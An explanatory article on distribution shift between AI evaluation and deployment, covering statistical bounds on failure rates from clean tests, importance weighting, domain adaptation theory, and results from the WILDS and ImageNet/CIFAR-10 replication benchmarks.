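# Distribution shift between evaluation and deployment, and the limits of behavioral assurance

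## What a test result says about later use

Developers usually test an AI system before it goes into use by giving it a set of inputs and scoring its outputs. The score describes the system's behavior on those inputs. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model because of its score, or a company that releases a chat assistant because it passed its safety tests, also assumes that the inputs in real use will resemble those in the test. The test distribution is the mix of inputs and conditions in the evaluation, and the deployment distribution is the mix in real use. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a result came from and the one to which someone applies it.

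Behavioral assurance is confidence in a system's safety that comes from observing its outputs on chosen inputs, without knowledge of its inner workings. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe behavioral evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) as the main methods of AI assurance today. They think this evidence is often adequate for narrow claims, such as those about demographic bias, but inadequate for the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

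Even a narrow claim holds only for some range of uses. Engineers set out such claims in a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarizing documents within approved enterprise environments. The task and setting named in that claim describe a deployment distribution. If employees start pasting in source code and asking for bug fixes, good results on summaries are no evidence about the new use.

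### Why a held-out test works

If the test and deployment distributions are the same, a test can estimate how well a system will perform in deployment. Testers run the system on examples that the developers kept out of training and assign each output a loss, which can be as simple as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The system's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution. Because the system was neither trained on these examples nor chosen for doing well on them, its average loss on the test approaches the risk as the sample grows.

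How near follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, restate for their own proofs. For $n$ independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, the test average $\hat R$ and the risk $R$ satisfy

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R - R| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the measured failure rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one in at least 95% of tests. Behavioral testing is attractive largely because this guarantee does not depend on the model's size or design. A tester who does not know how the system works gets the same guarantee as its designer.

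A margin of 1.4 points is too coarse for failures that ought to be very rare. There the usual result is that the testers saw no failure at all, and a sharper calculation applies. Let the system fail with probability $r$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

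The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/100,000, or 0.003%, about one failure in 33,000 uses. The 95% confidence is a property of the test procedure. A system with a failure rate above this bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

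Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. They credit the formula to Hanley, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, says it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975 and that its origin is unknown. The review also says regulators have drug companies use $3/n$ even to assign a frequency to side effects that are found only after approval. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because $3/n$ is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

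The review also applies the rule to subgroups, which have higher bounds because they contain fewer trials. If only 200 of the 100,000 trials were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh speakers is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 500 times the bound for the full test. Dependence between trials also raises the bound. Testers who write 100 scenarios and generate 1,000 paraphrases of each have 100,000 trials, but if the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, they have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%.

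### How the inputs and the right answers can change

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. The definitions here follow *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a student might install a spam filter that was tested on office mail. The student gets fewer invoices and more party invitations than the office workers, but they broadly agree on what counts as spam.

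Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while what each outcome looks like stays the same. Suppose a flu test kit detects 90% of flu cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of people without flu. In January, when 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, 82% of its positive results are correct. In June, when 2% have flu, only 27% of positive results are correct. The kit and the symptoms of flu haven't changed, but a cough is weaker evidence of flu in June because fewer patients have it. A correction therefore has to adjust for how common flu is, rather than how common coughs are.

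With concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that still favors Paris Saint-Germain when a user asks which team Messi plays for, though he has moved to Inter Miami. A test from 2022 would have rightly marked the old answer correct.

The names for types of distribution shift are easy to apply but hard to justify. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) considers the most common mistake in this area to be naming a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable actually is. Researchers have also found that the loss of accuracy varies from case to case on WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts.

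### Correcting a test for a different mix of inputs

Under covariate shift, a tester can sometimes calculate the deployment risk from the old test. The tool is the importance weight: how many times more common an input is in deployment than in the test. Write $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the frequency of an input $x$ under the two distributions, and $L(x)$ for the system's average loss on that input. Then

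$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[w(x)\,L(x)\right],$$

where $w(x) = p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is the weight. The deployment risk is the test average of weight times loss.

Suppose an assistant is tested on 90% programming questions and 10% medical ones. It fails on 1% of the programming questions and 8% of the medical ones, so its test failure rate is 1.7%. In use, the two topics are equally common. Programming questions therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and medical questions a weight of 0.5/0.1, which is 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1% plus 0.1 × 5 × 8%, or 4.5%, which is what a fresh test on the new mix would show on average. The corrected estimate is less precise because half of its weight now falls on a tenth of the test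 data.

The derivation relies on two conditions. First, $L(x)$ must be the same in the test and in use, which requires that the right answers have not changed. Second, $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ must be above zero wherever $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ is, or the fraction is undefined. This means that every deployment input could have appeared in the test. The set of inputs a distribution can produce is called its support, so the second condition is that the test's support covers deployment's support.

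Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call these strong assumptions. Together they are enough to estimate the deployment risk without any labeled examples from deployment. But unlabeled deployment inputs contain no information about whether the right answers have changed, so checking that they haven't requires labeling some of those inputs.

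If both conditions hold, a limit on the weights also limits the deployment risk. Suppose no input is more than 10 times as common in use as in the test. Then $w(x)L(x)$ is never more than $10\,L(x)$, and the deployment risk is at most 10 times the test risk. The bound of 0.003% from 100,000 clean trials becomes 0.03%. The risk would rise tenfold only if all of the system's failures fell on inputs that had become 10 times as common, so the increase would usually be smaller.

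The weights are hard to know for a chat assistant because almost every long prompt is unique, so nobody can look up how often it occurs. Analysts can sort prompts into topics and compute a weight for each topic, as above, but they then assume that the failure rate within a topic is the same in the test and in use. Medical questions written by doctors for a test may have little in common with those asked by frightened patients, so the assistant may fail on them at different rates.

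### Inputs that the test could not contain

Now let the second condition fail. The system has passed its 100,000 trials. In deployment, 99% of use resembles the test and 1% is a new kind of input that the test could not have produced, perhaps a file format that did not exist when the testers did their work. The system fails on 5% of these new inputs. Its true failure rate is

$$0.99 \times R_{\text{test}} + 0.01 \times 0.05 \;\ge\; 0.0005,$$

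which is at least 0.05%, about 17 times the original bound of 0.003%. At a million uses a day, the bound from the test allows 30 failures, and the real number is 500 or more.

The test was carried out correctly. The system may never fail on familiar inputs, in which case more trials of the same sort would also be clean and would only widen the gap between the bound and the true rate. After three million clean trials, the bound would be 0.0001%, and the true rate of 0.05% would be 500 times higher. A much smaller sample from real use would be more informative. By the rule of three, 6,000 randomly chosen deployment inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure at that rate, though it will be noticed only if someone checks the outputs.

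Zhao proves the general point for a learner with data from only one distribution, and the same argument applies to a tester. Suppose some inputs to a yes-or-no task occur in use but never in the test, and two possible worlds differ only in that the right answers for those inputs are reversed. The test data are the same in both worlds, so a tester must reach the same verdict in both. But each output the system gives on the new inputs is wrong in one of the two worlds. Guaranteeing that the system will be right on those inputs therefore requires a further assumption about how they relate to the tested ones, which the test data cannot provide.

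### A bound that allows for unfamiliar inputs

There is a well-known theorem that needs neither matching support nor unchanged answers. Ben-David and colleagues consider a classifier $h$ that chooses between two labels. They have labeled data from a source domain $S$, which plays the part of the test here, and want to bound the error in a target domain $T$, the deployment. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of samples,

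$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the classifier's error in the source domain.

The second measures how much the source and target inputs differ with respect to $\mathcal H$, the family of classifiers from which $h$ comes. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence $\hat d$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. Estimating it requires sample inputs from both domains but no correct answers, which makes it useful in practice.

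The square-root term accounts for the finite size of those samples. Here $m'$ is the number of unlabeled inputs from each domain, and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two domains. The bound includes this term instead of assuming that the right answers carry over from one domain to the other. If the right answers have changed so much that no single classifier can do well on both, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is weak.

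The theorem is correct and explains what transfer depends on, but the numerical bounds it gives are mostly too loose to be useful, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. They illustrate it by classifying Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing as favorable or unfavorable. Their classifiers have a VC dimension of 1,601, and each product type has at most 6,000 unlabeled reviews. With those values and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain, even for a simple linear classifier.

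Data alone would not make the bound usable either. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labeled examples from the target domain, and as the paper notes, anyone with enough of those could do without the source data. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which is intractable to compute even for linear ones. The paper therefore uses an approximation that can only underestimate the divergence, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

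Even with unlimited data and a $\lambda$ of zero, the theorem would be of limited use in the example with 1% new inputs. The two distributions differ in 1% of their mass, so half the divergence can reach 1%, and the theorem then caps the failure rate at about 1.003%. We could get the same figure without the theorem by assuming that the system fails on every new input.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 such bounds and remark that very few papers in the field compute the value of the bound they propose. They then adapted four for neural networks and tried them on images of digits and on chest X-rays. In these experiments, the right answer for each input stayed fixed and the test could have produced every deployment input. All four bounds were initially above 1, and therefore uninformative. Some became informative once they used part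 of the data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. The bound based on importance weights was the tightest that could be computed from observable data. Usable guarantees therefore exist in favorable conditions, but they require the same two assumptions as before.

The divergence can also serve as a reasonable warning sign of lost accuracy, though it comes with no guarantee. In the Amazon experiments, the more easily a trained classifier could tell two product types apart, the more accuracy a sentiment classifier tended to lose when moved from one to the other.

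### What a clean test can miss

A report of zero failures can mislead even when later inputs resemble the test inputs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking of any claim that no harm occurred how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

A measured failure rate includes only the failures that testers defined and noticed. If they grade summaries only for accuracy, a system that inserts confidential names into accurate summaries gets a perfect score, even when the test inputs are typical of later use. If graders notice only a fraction $s$ of the failures, $n$ trials with no observed failures bound the true rate at $3/(sn)$. For 100,000 trials, that bound is 0.003% if graders catch every failure, 0.006% if they catch half, and 0.3% if they catch one in a hundred.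 If the grading scheme does not cover a kind of failure at all, $s$ is zero and the test puts no bound on its rate.

A test can miss failures that are too rare for its sample size, even when the inputs are right and the graders are attentive. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 trials in a test. At ten million uses a day, it would fail about ten times a day. This is the only gap that more trials of the same kind can close, but showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Sample size also limits OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT failure rates from replayed conversations.

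For AI systems that work through long tasks, the guide's "for how long" can be a question of support, meaning whether the tests include runs that long, and not only of how much testing was done. A hundred thousand ten-minute tests add up to nearly two years of running time, but none of them shows what the system does on the second day of a task.

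## The WILDS benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts

Before 2020, much research on distribution shift used artificial changes, such as noise added to photographs or new colors for handwritten digits. A model can handle these and still fail under the changes it encounters in practice. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets to study natural shifts. They split each dataset along real boundaries, such as those between hospitals, cameras, countries or users, then trained a model on one side and tested it on the other.

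A domain is the data from one source, such as a single hospital or camera. The in-distribution score measures performance on fresh data of the kind the model was trained on, as a developer's held-out test would. The out-of-distribution score measures performance on data from other domains, which is closer to what a customer in a new place would experience.

Specialists in each field helped choose the datasets. Each dataset had to have a shift that substantially lowered the scores of standard models and a task that resembled a real use. Its training data also had to come from several domains, so that a learning method had some chance of detecting what varies between them.

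### New domains and changed proportions

Koh and colleagues describe all the data as a mixture. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ and makes up a share $q_d$ of the whole:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

In a subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain but in different proportions, whereas in domain generalization the test domains do not appear in the training data.

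A tester can say much more about the first case. If only the proportions of the domains change, accuracy on the new mix is a weighted average of the accuracies on each domain, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Scoring each domain separately gives this lower bound, but it does not apply to a hospital that the test left out.

Five of the ten datasets involve new domains, one involves changed proportions, and four combine the two. FMoW, a set of satellite images, combines both. The model learns to recognize types of land use from images taken before 2013, and is scored on images from 2016 onward by its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. On those later images, one model was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. This gap appeared only on the later images, so a tester who compared regions on images from the training years would have missed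 it.

The table gives Koh and colleagues' published scores for models trained in the standard way, by minimizing average loss on the training data. The scores are percentages, except for PovertyMap's, which are correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth.

| Dataset and task | Measure | In-distribution comparison | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals in photos from new cameras | Macro F1 | Familiar cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
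| Camelyon17: tumors in slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | Training hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments in new batches of cell images | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of new kinds of molecule | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in new countries | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, by identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Overall average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
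| FMoW: land use in later years, by region | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: wealth in new countries | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star ratings by new reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy across users | Overall average | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150: code completion in new repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Familiar repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

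### Tumors in a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small patches of microscope images, taken from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the center of a patch contains tumor tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital held out for testing.

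Earlier work suggests that the main cause is staining, since hospitals dye their tissue samples differently. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that scanners also varied, with three of the five hospitals using one type and the other two each using a different type.

Accuracy also varied between new hospitals. The model scored 84.9% at the remaining hospital, which Koh and colleagues used to choose training settings. They picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the 70.3% comes from a deliberately hard case. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduced the drop with slightly different training settings, reporting accuracy of 96.6% on the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on the other two.

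Chance in training also had a large effect. The 70.3% is an average over ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points at the test hospital. Some runs did well everywhere, but nothing in the training or validation data reliably identified them. For this reason, the WILDS maintainers advise developers in their *get started* guide not to rely on Camelyon17 alone.

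### Animals at new cameras

Ecologists use motion-triggered cameras to photograph wild animals. iWildCam has 203,029 of these photos from 323 cameras, and the model must classify each by the animal species in it or as empty. The training photos come from 243 cameras and the test photos from 48 others. Lighting, angle, vegetation and the local animals differ between cameras. Koh and colleagues think that models probably learn to associate particular species with particular locations.

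Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0, but accuracy, which weights every photo equally, fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare antelope counts as much as the "empty" label, which applies to about a third of the photos. The F1 score for a species is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the fraction of photos given that label that really show the species, and recall $R$ is the fraction of the species' photos that get the label.

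The same model on the same photos lost either 16 points or 4, depending on the metric. Someone discarding empty frames could move this model to new cameras with little loss, but a conservationist looking for endangered species could not, and would not have learned this from accuracy alone.

### A good average and a bad subgroup

CivilComments consists of 448,000 comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or not. Each comment also has labels for whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. For each identity, Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments, which gives 16 groups. Average accuracy was 92.2% over all comments but 56.0% in the worst group.

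This failure can occur without any new kind of comment, since the training data include every group. Small groups barely affect the average, so a high average can hide the failure. If the worst group made up 1% of comments, 92.6% accuracy on the rest would give an overall score of 92.2%. A website whose users often discuss the identity mentioned in those comments would get much worse results than the average suggests. Depending on the group, the model would either miss abuse or remove harmless comments.

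### Comparing scores on the same test data

A model may score lower in a new place because the data there is harder for any model, so the drop alone does not prove that the shift caused it. For example, a wheat detector trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in North America, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a detector trained there would score lower than the European one does on European fields. Isolating the effect of the shift requires testing both detectors on the same images and varying only their training data.

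Researchers rarely have enough data from the test domains to train a second model on it alone, which would be the ideal comparison. In the mixed-to-test comparison, they instead replace part of the original training data with data from the test domains, keep the total about the same, and score the new model on the remaining test data. If it does well, the test examples were learnable, and the original model did worse because it had not been trained on similar ones. For GlobalWheat, the new model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so the shift lowered performance by at least about 14 points. The true drop may be larger, since the new model had to learn both kinds of field at once.

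This control can shrink or widen the apparent drop. On FMoW, a model scored 57.4% on images from the training years and 32.8% on later ones, a gap of nearly 25 points. With the mixed-to-test control, the gap was 16 points, so up to a third of the original gap came from harder images. On RxRx1, the control widened the gap from 6 points to 10, because the test batches had slightly more of the cell type that models handle best, which had concealed part of the loss.

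A dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected shows why the control matters. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training them specifically on those groups did not reduce the disparities. The cause was therefore more likely to be noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, than a distribution shift.

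Only RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap have the mixed-to-test control in the main table. The other six rows need more careful reading:

- For iWildCam and Py150, Koh and colleagues assigned many cameras and code repositories to the two sides at random, so they expected both sides to be equally hard. This is reasonable but not exact. The same animal classifier had an accuracy of 62.7% on one random set of new cameras and 71.6% on another.
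- OGB-MolPCBA compares the official split with a random one, which changes both the training and the test molecules.
- CivilComments and Amazon compare an overall average with a low-scoring part of the data. The gap shows that performance is uneven, but the low-scoring part may simply be harder.
- Camelyon17 compares different hospitals, though a smaller experiment supplies part of the missing control.

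In that experiment, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, about 6% of the test patches, into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, and moving more slides might have raised it further. The full 23-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because the in-distribution patches came from the same slides as the training patches. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, has the same overlap in its Camelyon17 tests and treats its within-hospital scores as upper bounds.

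The Amazon gap has little to do with new reviewers. Accuracy for the worst-served users was similar whether or not the model had seen them in training. Chance also contributes to the gap. If every user had 100 reviews and the model were equally accurate for all users, random variation alone would put the 10th percentile near 66%, 6 points below the average.

### Training methods that were meant to help

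Koh and colleagues also tested three methods designed to make models less sensitive to the domain. CORAL penalizes a neural network if the means and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on the worst training domain instead of the average loss.

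On nine of the ten datasets, these methods did not clearly improve on ordinary training, and some did far worse. On the tumor patches, accuracy was 70.3% with ordinary training, 68.4% with Group DRO, 64.2% with IRM and 59.5% with CORAL. On the cell images, IRM reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%. The best result for a new domain was on iWildCam, where CORAL scored 32.8, less than 2 points above ordinary training.

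The exception was comment toxicity, where Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% by giving more weight to a minority already in the training data. That was still 22 points below the original average. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code sampling the minority more often, not to the penalties. Extra weight cannot help with groups that have no training examples, such as patients from a new hospital.

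These results do not rule out a training method that works. The three methods mostly originated in other settings, and Koh and colleagues left specialized remedies for staining differences out of this comparison. Still, when *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* added unlabeled data to eight of the datasets in December 2021, methods that used the data also had limited success. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings improved ordinary training by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. A new method can therefore appear better only because the method it is compared with was poorly tuned.

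### Scores from large pretrained models

The scores in the table are now historical, and better results were possible even at the time. Koh and colleagues chose common, fairly small models that other researchers could train. In an earlier competition on a fuller version of the RxRx1 images, the top teams reached nearly perfect accuracy on new batches. They used larger networks and exploited the layout of the experiments and some labels from the test batches.

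Later progress is best documented for iWildCam. Goyal (2023) started from CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, and adapted it to animal photos with the objective used in its pretraining. This method, FLYP, had the highest macro F1 reported at the time. The table compares it with the leading earlier entries and the original model.

| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
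| Original ResNet-50, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 with a later training method | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model Soups, combining over 70 large transformers | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| FLYP, large vision transformer | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

By 2023, the best model scored almost as high on new cameras as the original model had on familiar ones. But the gap between scores on familiar and new cameras had shrunk by only about 2 points. A developer who judged any of these models by its score on familiar cameras would have overestimated its score on new ones by at least about 14 points.

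Other comparisons also favor pretraining. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained four network designs both from scratch and from pretrained versions. Pretraining raised their average score from 50.1 to 66.5 on iWildCam, from 25.3 to 47.8 on FMoW and from 77.7 to 86.7 on Camelyon17. The study used its own protocol, so these scores are not comparable with those in the tables above. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official Camelyon17 split but takes its image features from an externally pretrained model, and does not present its results as a standard leaderboard entry.

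Pretraining also makes it harder to know what counts as a new domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test domains can leak into a model through its pretraining data. If those data included photos much like the ones from the test cameras, the model would already have seen similar images, even though the benchmark's training set contained none from those cameras. Users would still benefit from the better performance, but the higher score would be weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a place that pretraining had not covered.

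A better model doesn't remove the need for local tests either. *PRISM* moved eight large pathology models between every pair of Camelyon17 hospitals and measured their calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patches it gives an 80% chance of tumor do contain tumor. Calibration after the move depended mostly on the destination hospital, so a hospital would need to check it on its own slides.

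### Shifts that caused little or no drop

All ten WILDS datasets show a large performance drop because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets that did. Other real shifts they examined had much smaller effects. In BDD100K, a rejected dataset of driving scenes where models must identify the kinds of object present, performance did not fall substantially with new users, locations, weather or times. The team also tested models on new users and later periods in Yelp reviews, and on later periods and different product categories in Amazon reviews. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops.

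The driving scenes also show that the same change of inputs can reduce accuracy on one task but not another. Earlier studies found that models lost accuracy under the same kinds of shift in BDD100K when they had to locate objects or trace their outlines. Koh and colleagues suspect that these shifts reduce accuracy more on such harder tasks.

Some choices within the ten datasets also made large drops in performance more likely. The test hospital was the most distinctive one, the test molecules came from the rarest structural groups, and several scores cover only the group or region where the model did worst. These choices suit a benchmark meant to challenge new training methods, but they make its average drop a poor predictor of the drop in an ordinary deployment.

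WILDS is therefore strong evidence that large drops happen under realistic conditions, but it does not measure how often. Readers cannot estimate the frequency from the ratio of accepted to rejected datasets, because Koh and colleagues give only examples of the datasets they rejected, not a full count of those they considered. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose a sample of real deployments before knowing the results, and then report every result.

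## When a score on one test set predicts the score on another

WILDS shows how far a model's score can fall in a new setting. A developer choosing between two models also wants to know whether the one that scored higher on the test will do better in use. Research on this question grew out of an experiment that tried to avoid distribution shift.

### Rebuilding two image test sets

The CIFAR-10 dataset has small photos in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photos in 1,000. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the procedure used to make the original (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

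The researchers took candidate images from the original sources, which were an older image collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. They matched the original Flickr search terms and used only photos from about the same years as the originals, because cars and phones have changed since then. Two graduate students on the team labeled the CIFAR-10 images, as students had for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as the original project had. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, and at least ten workers judged each image. The finished test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

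Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows six of the models. Its last column, calculated from their accuracies, gives the error rate on the new images divided by the error rate on the original test set.

| Test set and model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Points lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
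| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 times |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 times |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 times |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 times |

### Why overfitting is an unlikely cause

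Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set and $D$ the distribution it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new ones. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket measures overfitting. Researchers had adjusted their models for years to do well on the old test images, which could have inflated the scores. The middle bracket measures distribution shift. The last bracket measures the effect of chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, this effect is unlikely to exceed 1 point, so it cannot explain a fall of 11 points.

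Telling overfitting from shift requires the scores of many models, not just one. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so the advantage of later models grew. This growth is strong evidence against the usual kind of overfitting. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, later models would have benefited more from it, and their advantage would have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues note, however, that the comparison would not reveal overfitting that had raised every model's score by the same amount.

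"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" showed that small choices in data collection can change scores substantially. The researchers made three ImageNet test sets from one pool of Flickr photos. All three had checked labels, but they differed in how often workers had selected the images as examples of their class. When workers had selected the images 93% of the time on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. At 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73%, 11.8 points lower. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks tested.

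The exact cause is still uncertain. The main ImageNet results come from the 73% set, which the team matched to the original images. Workers selected the originals 71% of the time, so by this measure the new images should have been slightly easier. But many of the images received only about ten judgments, so selection frequency is a rough estimate, and two sets could match on it and still differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues conjecture that small differences in human annotation are the cause. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, people did about equally well on the old and new images, so whatever changed mainly affected the models.

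### A straight line through thousands of models

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the original, the points lay close to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and scored them on data from the training distribution and on data shifted in many ways.

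Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages eventually fails. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues' line would give a model with a perfect old score only 96.3% on the new images. Miller and colleagues therefore rescale both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 97.7% into about 2, which spreads out the scores near the top. The line is then

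$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v.$$

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over all images gives an accuracy of

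$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

After the probit rescaling, accuracy on any test set is a straight-line function of skill, so the accuracies on two test sets are straight-line functions of each other. A harder test set lowers all the scores but leaves the models in the same order. This explanation works only if the same images are hard for all models, and Recht and colleagues do not claim that it is the true one.

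The table shows some of Miller and colleagues' results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training data | New test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
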